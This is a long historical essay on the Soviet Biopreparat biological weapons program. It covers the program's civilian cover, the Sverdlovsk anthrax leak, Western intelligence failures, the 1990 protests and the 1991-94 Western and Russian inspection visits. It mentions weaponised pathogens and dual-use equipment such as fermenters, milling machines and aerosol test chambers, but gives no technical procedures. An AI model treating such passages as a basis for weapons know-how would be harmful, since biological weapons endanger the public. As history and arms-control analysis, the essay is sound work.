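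The offensive program against people was called Ferment, the Russian word for "enzyme", or Problem F. The program against crops and livestock was called Ecology. Both names would have looked natural in a biologist's papers. *Russia's Major Elements of the Soviet BW Program (1973-1992)* (2011), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, also lists Problem 5 and a modernization program called Metol. It describes the extent of Problem 5's offensive work as unclear, so this defensive cover may have been less separate from the weapons program than its participants believed.

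New officers learned the truth indirectly. At Omutninsk, Alibek first signed forms describing top secret research for defensive purposes. A KGB officer then reminded him that a treaty prohibited biological weapons and said the Americans had signed it too, but "we believe that the Americans are lying". By Alibek's account, the officer never said outright that the Soviet Union was making such weapons. The conversation took five minutes, and no official raised a question of ethics with him again in his career.

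All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had also attended briefings where the KGB accused the United States of running an offensive program and concluded that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought these were crude. The briefings gave a reason for breaking the treaty to staff who knew about it and understood what their work was for.

Staff at headquarters kept up the civilian pretense, though it probably fooled nobody there. A KGB officer who brought secret papers to Alibek's office would wait for the secretary to leave before he spoke, because the secretaries officially did not know what Biopreparat did. Alibek suspected that his driver had worked it out from scraps of conversation.

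Leitenberg writes that military officials also habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, though Gorbachev certainly knew that the program existed. Versions of the defensive legend outlasted the Soviet Union. In an interview that Zilinskas quotes, the head of the institute that Ovchinnikov once directed recently praised him for winning support for "biosecurity programs" under decrees of 1973, 1981 and 1985.

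### How many people worked there, and how many knew

Alibek estimated that more than 60,000 people worked in the whole biological weapons program in the late 1980s, about 30,000 of them at Biopreparat. Other accounts put Biopreparat's staff at 30,000 to 40,000.

Counts of the sites depend on what an author includes. FAS's *Biopreparat* lists about 40 research and production facilities for the organization, a dozen of them major complexes. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 for the entire program, including those of the defense, agriculture and health ministries. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless some of Biopreparat's 40 facilities did no weapons work, which is quite possible.

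No source gives the number of employees who knew the programs' purpose, but published claims allow a rough upper limit. FAS describes the staff as more or less evenly divided between work on new weapons and work on cures and antidotes. By Alibek's figure of 30,000 employees, about 15,000 people would have worked on weapons. Zilinskas writes that most of those who worked on the offensive programs did not know their ultimate purpose, so fewer than 7,500 people, or less than a quarter of Biopreparat, would have known it.

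The true figure could be well below that. Scientists with doctorates were a minority in the program, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, although technicians also acquired sensitive knowledge. The calculation combines loose estimates from different sources, and "knowing" is a matter of degree, since a technician might have suspected what his laboratory was for without anyone confirming it. Some of Alibek's classmates at Tomsk guessed that the recruits were going to biological facilities before they had left, and one joked that people in those programs didn't last more than a couple of years.

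Access to the program required a special "F" clearance. Even with it, Biopreparat's managers were not allowed to know about top-level decisions, such as how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. Thousands of people may therefore have known that they were helping to make weapons, but only a very small group could have described the whole program.

### The agriculture and health ministries

Two existing civilian ministries also did weapons work. The Ministry of Agriculture ran the Ecology program through a division it called the Main Directorate for Scientific and Production Enterprises. According to Alibek and Handelman, it put many of its facilities in the middle of towns and cities to disguise their military connection. Alibek grew up opposite one of them, a rusting factory in Alma-Ata called Biokombinat. Neighborhood children crawled through the fence to play and sometimes found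 canisters painted army green. Years later, he learned from old reports that the factory had made weapons against crops and livestock until the early 1960s.

Hiding a site in a city let the ministry conceal it among the ordinary factories already there, but it also put far more people at risk from an accident than a site in the forest would have.

The health authorities had been involved since at least 1928, when a decree ordered the People's Health Commissariat, which ran at least 35 research institutions, to carry out military requests connected with biological warfare. Zilinskas knows of no other country where a national health agency took a direct part in an offensive program. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, Problem 5 later drew on the expertise of civilian facilities in the same way.

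By the 1970s the anti-plague system had more than a hundred facilities in eleven Soviet republics. Most of its work was ordinary public health, and its part in the offensive program was minor. Its scientists studied disease outbreaks in the field and had orders to report especially virulent strains to Biopreparat and the Ministry of Defense. Military analysts monitored their projects and requested whatever interested them, so a scientist could contribute to a weapon by doing his normal job.

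The Volgograd institute was an exception among the anti-plague institutes. From 1971 the government assigned it entirely to Problem 5, and it had no field stations or local outbreaks to study. From 1983 to 1990 it worked closely with Biopreparat's institutes at Obolensk and Lyubuchany on two animal diseases that can also infect people. When Gorbachev approved a gradual reduction of the weapons program in 1987, the Health Ministry dropped its offensive work fairly quickly. It could do so without losing its purpose because its main work had always been public health.

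### How much of the civilian work was real

Witnesses and historians agree that Biopreparat did some civilian work but differ on how much it mattered. Alibek writes that its primary function was to develop and produce weapons, and he describes the new institutes as disguised weapons installations. According to FAS, Biopreparat was responsible for most Soviet biotechnological production by the 1980s. Rimmington similarly writes that by 1988 it controlled domestic production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines, and that Alibek himself dealt with Western pharmaceutical companies on its behalf.

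Rimmington's and Alibek's accounts differ partly because of timing. Rimmington dates the growth of the civilian side mainly to the years after 1985, whereas Alibek spent the late 1970s in laboratories that the army had sent him to. They also measure different things. An organization could produce a lot of medicine even if the generals cared only about the weapons, and a few secret laboratories could determine its purpose without employing most of its staff.

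Accounts also differ on the origins of the older plants. In Alibek's account, Omutninsk was a pesticide plant that the army later expanded, while Rimmington believes that planners intended it for both civilian and military use from the beginning. Kutsenogii's history presents Berdsk as a pioneer of civilian biotechnology. The plant later sold biological products to farmers under the name Sibbiofarm, which supports at least part of this description. These sales do not rule out a wartime assignment that the plant's director would prefer not to mention.

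After the Cold War, American and European programs paid to convert Biopreparat's facilities and gained access to them. Leitenberg reports that these programs provided assurance that the sites were now doing legitimate research and business. The conversion shows that the staff and buildings could support civilian work, but not how much of it they had done before.

### What the witnesses were in a position to know

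Alibek is most useful on what he saw firsthand, such as the two passports, the pesticide plant and the KGB interview. He was first deputy to Kalinin, who himself took orders from the military, so his book's subtitle overstates his role by calling him the man who ran the program. He also gives full dialogue for conversations from more than twenty years earlier, which nobody could remember word for word.

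Alibek is less reliable on how the armed forces would have used the weapons. He writes that the Soviet Union had adapted single-warhead intercontinental missiles to carry biological agents by the 1970s, and he recalls a meeting in 1988 about arming the larger SS-18 missile. Leitenberg, without naming Alibek, rejects reports of such warheads because he and Zilinskas found no evidence that any existed. The meeting could still have taken place, since planners discuss many weapons that are never built. By his own account, Alibek had never met anyone from the unit involved before that meeting, and Biopreparat paid little attention to deployment.

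Igor Domaradskij, another Biopreparat scientist, stayed in Russia and published his recollections there in 1995. Wendy Orent, who co-wrote his English-language memoir, writes in *Return to Obolensk* that they emailed almost daily for nearly three years before meeting in person. She could therefore press him on details, though his memory was still the source. He claimed that the old weapons program was so unproductive in the late 1960s that commanders considered closing it. Zilinskas accepts this claim and cites a secret decree of August 1967 in support. But the decree called for Soviet preparations to match an American program, which suggests that the leadership was still interested.

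Leitenberg and Zilinskas compared many such accounts, so their history is more reliable than any single memoir. But most of their sources had worked for Biopreparat and had learned about military plans largely from colleagues in uniform, so when several of them repeated a claim, they may all have heard it from the same officers. Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992, which the two historians obtained in 2006, provide a separate check on the program's last years. They confirm that the Politburo discussed the program, under the name "Special Problems", from November 1986.

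When Zilinskas wrote in 2006, no one from the Ministry of Defense had spoken truthfully about the ministry's part of the Soviet biological weapons program, which he considered larger and more important than Biopreparat's. Biopreparat is therefore the best-known part of the program, although it had the most elaborate cover.

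## How long did the Biopreparat cover hold abroad, and why?

Western governments suspected the Soviet Union of violating the BWC almost as soon as the convention entered into force in 1975. But until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989, they did not understand that a nominally civilian organization was doing much of the work. The cover held for about fifteen and a half years, counting from the order that created Biopreparat in April 1974.

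American and British intelligence already suspected at least two Biopreparat plants in the 1970s, but apparently took them for military installations.

Most of the available evidence is American. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, whom FAS quotes, warn that an unknown number of reports by the CIA and perhaps other agencies are still classified. Analysts may have known more than the released papers show.

### Suspicion before 1979

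Between the world wars, Western agencies knew very little about Soviet biological weapons. In 1945 American forces captured two German intelligence officers, Walter Hirsch and Heinrich Kliewe, who had collected information about them from Soviet prisoners of war. Zilinskas judges that some of this information was wrong but much of it was worthwhile. Kliewe's list of weapons sites included the Moscow Chemical-Pharmaceutical Institute and a laboratory at a veterinary institute in Leningrad. Americans who trusted him had a reason to look at civilian institutes almost thirty years before Biopreparat existed.

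According to unnamed sources in a later newspaper report, *US Rejects Soviet Anthrax Claim*, US intelligence obtained information in 1975 that the Soviet Union was expanding production at Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk and Omutninsk when it should have been dismantling its plants. Most of the evidence was satellite photographs, which officials did not consider conclusive. They decided not to raise the matter with Moscow, partly to protect détente, the easing of tension between the two governments.

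On 30 September 1975 the *Daily Telegraph* in London reported that the Russians were suspected of a "germ war violation", and in June 1976 it wrote of six suspect Soviet plants. NTI also names six places that American and British intelligence identified as possible weapons sites: Sverdlovsk, Zagorsk, Omutninsk, Berdsk, Pokrov and Aksu. The newspaper may have used the same list.

The suspicion about Omutninsk was correct. Satellites had probably photographed the new weapons complex at the pesticide plant, but the photographs could not show that the site belonged to a new organization with a civilian name.

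Analysts could not tell from photographs what went on inside the buildings either. Paperless Archives' *Soviet Biological Weapons Sverdlovsk 1979 Accident*, a description by a seller of declassified files, lists the features that reportedly made analysts suspicious of an institute in Sverdlovsk: tall incinerator stacks, large cold stores, animal pens, sentries and double barbed-wire fences. A laboratory that tested vaccines on animals might also need the stacks, cold stores and pens. The fences and sentries showed that the institute was secret, but so were many Soviet sites unrelated to weapons.

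### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk and killed between 66 and 68 people. The compound belonged to the Ministry of Defense, not to Biopreparat.

News of the deaths took six months to reach the West. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace it to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt, which printed a brief report of a germ accident in October 1979. That month the CIA considered an accident at a weapons site only one possible explanation for the deaths and found too little evidence to blame them on illegal storage.

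When more detailed reports appeared in early 1980, analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. They had collected some of the best evidence of the accident months before anyone recognized its importance.

American judgments then hardened quickly. On 3 March 1980 the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, wrote that the evidence "points strongly to an illegal store of biological agents", though it could not confirm that the Soviet Union was producing weapons. A CIA memorandum from about the same time called the evidence circumstantial but compelling. An interagency working group was more cautious about the program as a whole. By October 1981 it saw a "high probability" that the Soviet Union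 still had anthrax for weapons, but considered it only "possible" that Sverdlovsk still had an active program.

Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In March 1980 the news agency Tass called the American accusations part of a plan to speed up the arms race. The State Department asked for confidential talks between medical specialists from both countries. It was dissatisfied with the Soviet replies, and in August it arranged to consult the British.

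Both sides cared about how much anthrax had escaped, because a tiny release could have come from legal defensive research. A November 1980 column in The Washington Post argued that the number of spores was too large for such research. An Army report in 1981 estimated tens of kilograms, and the DIA's public estimate in 1986 was up to 10 kilograms.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to examine its case, but he was not convinced. American analysts thought that some victims had inhaled spores and that others had later eaten contaminated meat, because deaths continued for nearly two months. Meselson pointed out that there was no evidence of intestinal anthrax, which made him doubt the sources, mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time also told him he had noticed nothing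 unusual.

In April 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present the meat explanation in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Einsel (1988) reported the Washington meeting to the deputy director of central intelligence two days later in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak*. Meselson called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible". The CIA dismissed it in May in a report subtitled "The Deception Continues". The CIA criticized, for example, the claim that more men had died because the head of a household got the largest portion of meat. Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

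He changed his mind after visiting the city in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed inhalation anthrax, and nearly all the victims whose locations he could determine had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Studies from the 1950s showed that people could fall ill weeks after inhaling spores, so contaminated meat was not needed to explain why the deaths continued for so long. The CIA and DIA had identified the source correctly but were partly wrong about how people caught the disease.

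The amount of anthrax released remained in dispute. In 1994 Meselson estimated it at between a few milligrams and a gram, at most one ten-thousandth of the DIA's upper figure. American weapons experts thought this absurdly low, and Wampler and Blanton report that Alibek also said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

The outbreak convinced American agencies that the Soviet Union was breaking the treaty, but because the argument was about one military compound, it gave them no reason to look for a civilian organization. After the accident, Soviet officials built up anthrax production at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where Alibek developed a strain three times as lethal. The United States learned the full extent of that site only after the Soviet Union broke up.

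### The genetic engineering claims of 1984

The press came closer to uncovering the civilian network than the published intelligence did. In April and May 1984, *The Wall Street Journal* ran an eight-part series by William Kucewicz that relied on reports from Soviet émigrés. Kucewicz (1985) added in *Word From Behind the Iron Curtain* that a few scientists inside the Soviet Union had secretly warned a visiting Western colleague about a program to make new weapons through genetic engineering.

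ConvergenceRI's *Averting biological warfare* summarizes the newspaper's main charge. Under Yuri Ovchinnikov, vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, the Soviet Union had allegedly founded three laboratories in the past decade to study the military uses of genetics. They were in Moscow, in Leningrad, and at the Institute of Molecular Biology near Novosibirsk.

That last institute was Biopreparat's Vektor, and Ovchinnikov had indeed promoted the program. The newspaper had identified a real site and a real sponsor five years before Pasechnik defected.

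Some of the series' evidence was much weaker. It treated published papers by Ovchinnikov and his colleagues on cobra, scorpion and bee venom as the visible part of a secret weapons program. A critic replied within a week that laboratories in many other countries did similar work. William Beisel, who headed biological research for the US Defense Department at Fort Detrick, told ConvergenceRI's reporter that the difference between defensive and offensive research "all comes down to intent", but nobody could establish the intent of a venom study by reading it.

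Kucewicz was right about the program but, as his critics argued, wrong about the venom papers. In 1984, readers could reach his conclusion about the program only by trusting anonymous émigrés.

### What the Pentagon said in 1986

The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), part of a public campaign by the Reagan administration, concluded that the Soviet Union had gone far beyond what the BWC allowed. The agency said it had identified several installations, established and controlled by the Ministry of Defense, that could produce agents on a large scale and load them into weapons.

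It also came close to describing the civilian side. It said that staff at a number of microbiological institutes could work with highly infectious agents, and that the ministry funded and used much of their expertise for offensive purposes. But its chapter on how the Soviet program was organized covered the Chemical Troops, a force of some 45,000 in the army alone that trained to operate on contaminated battlefields. It did not mention Biopreparat or the 15th Directorate, which ran the weapons program.

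The agency had noticed that Soviet leaders made a biotechnology industry a top priority in 1974 and again in 1981. It attributed this to the country's need for better agriculture and public health, and complained that the Ministry of Defense was using the same technology for weapons. It did not see that one organization connected the civilian and military work.

Since this was a public booklet, the agency may have left out what it most wanted to protect. Wampler and Blanton also summarize an unsigned September 1992 memo from State Department records. Its author had been collecting accounts for years from former Soviet citizens involved in the weapons program, who described the transfer of weapons research to civilian institutes and the creation of Biopreparat. The summary does not give the date when the author first heard this, so someone in Washington could have known before 1989. Wampler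 and Blanton's summaries of the earlier documents do not mention Biopreparat.

### What Pasechnik added

The table compares the sites that outsiders suspected with the organizations that ran them. It draws on the 1975 intelligence, NTI's list, the *Wall Street Journal* series and Zilinskas's list of major weapons facilities.

| Site | When outsiders suspected it | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | by 1975 | Ministry of Defense |
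| Zagorsk | by 1975 | Ministry of Defense |
| Omutninsk | by 1975 | Biopreparat |
| Berdsk | by about 1979 | Biopreparat |
| Vektor, near Novosibirsk | by 1984, in the press | Biopreparat |

Pasechnik could explain what connected the last three. As an institute director, he knew how Biopreparat worked as a whole and could describe its size and its attempts to engineer new pathogens. According to NTI, he made the American and British governments realize they had underestimated the Soviet violation.

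### Why it took so long

The documents best support the explanation that the cover held because weapons work looked like ordinary microbiology. In its 1986 booklet, the Defense Intelligence Agency called research for peaceful and military purposes "virtually indistinguishable". Studies of how virulent a germ is, how it behaves in the air and how cheaply it can be grown are useful for both public health and weapons. The agency calculated that a plant could produce anthrax in 96 hours, so passing satellites had little chance of detecting production, whereas nuclear analysts could follow power lines to an enrichment plant.

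This explains why analysts could not prove their case, but it does less to explain what they suspected. They had identified Omutninsk from photographs by 1975, when its cover was only about a year old.

Biopreparat's civilian work also helped the cover hold, although sources disagree about how much of it there was. Christopher Davis writes in *Nuclear blindness* (1999) that civilian biotechnology never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any of Biopreparat's 52 sites, far less than FAS's even split would suggest. Davis's figure is hard to apply to every site, because he says some of the 52 were workshops and garages.

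The enormous size of the wider Soviet microbiological industry helped make Biopreparat's cover believable. By the DIA's figures, the industry made more than a million tons a year of single-cell protein, a livestock feed grown from microbes, so a large new building full of fermenters could easily belong to it.

Davis blames neglect. He writes that after the United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and the BWC followed, Western governments moved or retired their specialists, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. He uses "nuclear blindness" to mean the belief that only the size of an explosion mattered. Even in 1979, after the Sverdlovsk accident, a senior British policy official called the biological threat "nebulous".

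Davis was arguing that governments should take biological weapons more seriously, and he gives no figures for the cuts. But analysts seem to have looked closely at the satellite images from spring 1979 only after émigré newspapers reported the accident, which supports his account. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's low opinion of the intelligence from the 1970s is also consistent with it. Neglect is a weaker explanation for the 1980s, when the agencies wrote regularly about Soviet biological weapons but still did not describe the civilian network.

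The American and British governments had no insider in the early 1980s. The sources in the reports from those years that Wampler and Blanton summarize include émigrés, Sverdlovsk residents and two dentists who had heard about the deaths from doctors, though heavy deletions may hide better sources. Isolation from foreigners does not fully explain why the cover held. By Alibek's account, which NTI cites, Biopreparat's civilian identity made it easier for its staff to deal with Western scientists without arousing suspicion. These contacts helped the program as long as the Soviet participants kept to their story. Once an institute director defected and was willing to talk, the two governments made a formal protest in less than seven months.

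The other two explanations have less support. No released assessment shows analysts doubting that Moscow would break a treaty it had just signed. American and British agencies suspected a program before the treaty took effect, and in 1986 the DIA said it had seen no reduction in offensive work since the treaty took effect. The decision to keep quiet in 1975 shows that officials were reluctant to confront a treaty partner, but not that they believed it was complying.

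The United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. A special intelligence estimate of February 1982 endorsed the charge. A group of academic scientists argued that the toxins occurred naturally and that witnesses had mistaken showers of bee feces for chemical attacks (Tucker 2001). The US government had not withdrawn the charge when Tucker wrote, and he treated the affair as an unsolved mystery.

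The yellow rain dispute hurt the US government's credibility. Wampler and Blanton think it probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, and in the late 1980s other critics asked the next administration to review both allegations. Kucewicz had called his series "Beyond 'Yellow Rain'", which tied his claims about genetic engineering to the most disputed American charge. The controversy mainly made scientists and the public less ready to believe the intelligence agencies. It did not shake the agencies' own belief in a Soviet weapons program, and it began too late to explain the first seven or eight years of the cover.

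### The protests and denials of 1990

Britain quietly shared Pasechnik's information with the United States. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989 but did not mention it. The two leaders had other urgent business, including the future of Germany.

Soviet officials expected questions and argued about how to answer them. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, traces the argument through papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry circulated a draft resolution to fifteen people. It proposed exchanging some information with the Americans and telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation.

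The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He denied that there had been an accident at the military compound and argued that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet claim that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew what he called "unfortunate ambiguous wording". Two Central Committee staff members, one of them Katayev, still complained that he had no right to disclose such information.

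On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors in Moscow, Jack Matlock and Rodric Braithwaite, delivered a joint protest. They told Alexander Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, that their governments had information about a large secret biological weapons program. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but Bessmertnykh's notes support the May date, and Leitenberg's own count of later Western approaches starts in May.

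Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the military-industrial complex, wrote to Gorbachev about the program on 15 May. Hoffman considers the letter very selective and another case of officials deceiving their own president. The letter still gave Gorbachev at least some details in writing before he next discussed the subject with Bush.

Two days later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took the US secretary of state, James Baker, sightseeing in Zagorsk, which is famous for its monastery. The town also had the Ministry of Defense's Institute of Virology and had been on the American list of suspected sites since 1975. In the car, Baker handed Shevardnadze a short paper on what the Americans knew. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be true but would look into it.

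Bush raised the matter privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June, and Baker gave Shevardnadze another paper in July. At the end of July, officials met twice in Zaikov's office to draft the reply, which included the sentence "We have no biological weapons". Shevardnadze used the reply as his talking points with Baker at the start of August. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to an "unpleasant story" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty.

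Three weeks after that meeting, the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* reported that an accident at a secret military site had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and called for an investigation. The Soviet foreign minister was still denying this account abroad.

Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials, including Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, pressed Gorbachev or Shevardnadze to close the program. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. He was facing food shortages, independence movements and hard-liners whose support he needed, in what Leitenberg considers the weakest period of his rule. After long negotiations, Soviet officials agreed to let American and British experts visit some of the sites in January 1991.

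## What did foreign visitors find when they were let in?

In January 1991 a joint American and British team of fifteen people, including interpreters, visited four Biopreparat institutes and spent about two days at each. They saw test chambers and huge fermenters. Their hosts were often evasive, and the visitors did not believe what they were told, but they could not prove that the institutes had worked on weapons.

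The team's official reports were still classified a decade later, so the best accounts come from people who were there. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in every visit from 1991 to 1994 and described them in *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly 2002). Ken Alibek hosted the 1991 team on behalf of Biopreparat. The two men describe several of the same incidents, but their accounts are not fully independent because Kelly cites Alibek's memoirs.

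### How the hosts prepared

Kelly and Alibek give different reasons for the choice of institutes. Kelly writes that Pasechnik had known all four well and that recent, detailed information about them was available. Alibek and Handelman write that Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, told Alibek to decide which sites it could "sacrifice". Alibek considered Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad the easiest choice, because the visitors were bound to ask for it and Biopreparat believed it had already removed the evidence. He thought the large fermenters at the Omutninsk and Stepnogorsk plants would give the program away, and neither plant was on the list. Negotiators from both sides had to agree on the sites, so both accounts may be true. The Ministry of Defense refused to open any of its own sites.

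The negotiators also had to settle the length of the visits, the rules for recording, the vaccinations and the size of the team. Kelly regrets the delay because it gave the Soviets time to clean up the institutes and prepare their cover stories. Alibek confirms that they did. Biopreparat had dismantled some of its explosive test chambers, and just before the team arrived he ordered staff to disinfect Obolensk and Koltsovo completely.

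Biopreparat also planned to waste the visitors' time. Managers told the bus driver not to hurry and told the institute directors to stock up on vodka and cognac. At Lyubuchany, the first stop, the director talked about his research for most of the morning and then served a large lunch, which left only a few hours for the inspection. Some delays were genuine, but when bad weather forced the team's plane to land in Sverdlovsk on the way to Siberia, the visitors suspected another trick.

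### Inside the institutes

At Obolensk the director told the visitors they could see whatever they wanted, but warned that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine. According to Kelly, the hosts used this rule to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing aerosols, fine particles that carry an agent through the air. Alibek later admitted that the precaution was unnecessary, since the laboratories had just been disinfected.

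Christopher Davis, who led the British group, worked for Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, according to Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*. He had brought a map, which Alibek assumed came from satellite photographs, and pointed to the building with the newest and largest explosive chamber. A scientist there named Petukhov said he had lost the key to one of the rooms. When he finally opened it, he said the light bulb had burned out. Davis took out a flashlight, and Petukhov tried to grab it.

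After an argument, the hosts let Davis use the flashlight. He saw dents and pits in the walls near the door, the kind of marks that fragments from an explosion leave. Petukhov told him that workers had made the marks with hammers while fitting a badly built door.

Biopreparat had given its staff a better answer, but Petukhov forgot it. He was supposed to say that the institute did use explosives, to learn how biological aerosols behave and how to protect soldiers from them. That would have attributed the marks to defensive research, which the BWC allows.

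At Koltsovo the visitors walked past steel fermenters that Alibek thought were larger than any Western company would use to make vaccines. The hosts kept them on the ground floor, below the laboratories that worked on smallpox, Ebola and Marburg. When the visitors asked to take air samples and swabs, Alibek said he had no instructions about letting samples leave the country. He offered to ask for permission if they would wait in Siberia for the answer, and they dropped the request. He was relieved that they had no equipment for detecting viral DNA, because he believed it would have found smallpox.

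Technical staff at Koltsovo admitted to the visitors that they were studying smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. Kelly calls this the most serious incident at Koltsovo. Smallpox no longer occurred in nature, so the officials had trouble explaining why an institute of molecular biology had the virus. They also could not properly explain experiments with related viruses in a chamber equipped for explosions.

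In Leningrad, Alibek had forgotten about a milling machine that was too heavy to move. Such machines grind dried material into fine powder. When a visitor asked what it was for, the institute's deputy director said it milled salt. Kelly also reports this answer, and adds that the hosts said the institute's aerosol and explosive chambers were for agricultural projects.

### Why seeing the sites was not enough

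Two weeks after the team left, Biopreparat told the Military-Industrial Commission, probably correctly, that the foreigners had seen enough to be suspicious but could prove nothing. Davis had already told Alibek over dinner that he did not believe a word he was hearing, and his disbelief was probably justified.

The cleaning had removed much of the physical evidence, and samples might not have helped anyway. The Spectator (1993) reported that the Leningrad institute used harmless vaccine strains in its tests because it was in the middle of a city. A swab from its explosive chamber could therefore have supported the story that the institute did medical research.

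Most of the equipment was dual-use, and even the machines that filled bomblets with germs could be adapted for civilian work. Later in 1991 a team at Biomash, the equipment institute that Alibek also directed, began converting mobile filling lines into automated lines for vaccines, so a visitor who saw only the finished lines would have seen vaccine equipment.

Nobody had agreed on what a civilian laboratory should contain. The BWC's rule about peaceful purposes does not specify how much fermenter capacity a vaccine maker needs. To judge whether a tank was too big, a visitor had to know how much vaccine the country planned to make, and the host could always name a larger amount. The treaty's members knew of this problem and set up a group of experts to look for technical measures that could show whether a state was breaking the rule. The group first met in March 1992, according to a United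 Nations record of its mandate.

The contradictory answers about smallpox at Koltsovo were better evidence than the equipment. A fermenter can have both civilian and military uses, but the answers could not all be true, so someone was lying. This did not prove that the smallpox was for a weapon, because officials might also have lied to protect secret defensive research. The refusals at Obolensk were weaker evidence, since Soviet institutes hid so much that was harmless.

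### The return visit and Yeltsin's admission

Gorbachev had set no conditions in his invitation, but by late 1990 Soviet negotiators expected return visits. In December 1991 a Soviet team went to four American sites, three of which had been part of the offensive program that the United States ended in 1969. The team saw dilapidated storage bunkers, old fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons, and claimed the Americans had mothballed their program so they could restart it.

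The visit persuaded Alibek, an experienced weapons scientist on the team, that the official Soviet claim was wrong. A review on the website of the American documentary series Frontline describes his astonishment at learning that the Americans had kept to the treaty, contrary to what the KGB had told him.

The Soviet Union dissolved that month. Zilinskas recounts that Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, ordered an end to the offensive program some months later and publicly admitted in 1992 that it had violated the convention. According to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*, he admitted that it was still active. Kelly believes that pressure from the visits and the diplomacy encouraged the admission, which gave the American and British governments the confirmation their inspectors could not get from the institutes.

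It did not convince them that the work had stopped. Another defector reported violations involving the Leningrad institute, and on 22 August 1992 the British foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, and the American deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, protested to Moscow. On 14 September the three governments issued a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement. It recorded that Russia had stopped offensive research, dismantled its production lines, closed its test facilities and dissolved the Defense Ministry department in charge. Russia also agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets.

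The agreement provided for six working groups, whose subjects included converting old weapons plants and exchanging information about past programs. Kelly says only the visits to non-military sites took place. Visitors were supposed to determine whether a site had equipment or capacity that did not fit its stated purpose. This was a more practical test than the BWC's wording, but visitors still had to rely on each site's managers to state its purpose.

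Yeltsin also ordered an inquiry into the Leningrad institute. In November 1992 a commission of senior Russian academics spent four days there, with American and British observers. The observers ended up asking the questions while the academics watched. The commission then concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper, and the observers left deeply frustrated.

### What the later visits added

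Kelly lists four rounds of visits in all:

| Date | Visitors | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | American and British | Lyubuchany, Obolensk, Koltsovo, Leningrad |
| December 1991 | Soviet, with British observers | Dugway, Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff, Swiftwater |
| October 1993 and January 1994 | American and British | Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk, Obolensk |
| February and March 1994 | Russian | Vigo, Groton, Plum Island, Liverpool |

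In the third round, the parties had to decide what counted as a site because the agreement allowed only four. The plants at Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organizations that the visitors wanted to see, and the plant at Pokrov had an associated research institute. The Russian side treated each legal entity as a separate site and offered to open the neighboring organizations only if the visitors gave up another site on their list. An organization's formal affiliation could therefore keep foreigners out of a building even after they had entered the compound.

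The visits to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk still produced some of the best physical evidence of the whole process. The team found large-scale production equipment in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapon-filling lines. Containment, the barriers that keep germs inside a laboratory, was much stricter than the current work needed. Managers could explain a large tank by saying that the country needed a lot of pesticide, but it was harder to explain why a pesticide plant also needed germ-proof rooms and protection against attack. Kelly concludes that activity at the sites after 1975 broke the treaty, though he admits that the visits did not find a "smoking gun".

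Buildings were better evidence of what a site had been built for than of its current use, because a hardened hall stays hardened after the weapons work ends. The same was true in the United States, where the Russian team visited a former anthrax plant at Vigo, Indiana. The plant had lines for filling weapons, but they clearly dated from the 1940s, and the owners had kept the ruin only because demolition was expensive.

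### Drug companies and military sites

The pharmaceutical company Pfizer owned both Vigo and a site at Groton, Connecticut. It worried so much about its trade secrets that it agreed to the Russian visits only after Vice President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were uncomfortable but unlikely to have harmed the company. They still alarmed the whole American drug industry, and he considers its reaction one reason the US government rejected a proposed inspection system for the BWC in July 2001.

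In Liverpool, Evans Medical had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War, and the Russians suspected it of making anthrax. With advice from two British ministries, the company easily handled their requests and showed that it had never done any prohibited work. A legitimate company could therefore clear itself without revealing much, at least with help from its government. But Pfizer's resistance shows that people may refuse access for reasons unrelated to weapons.

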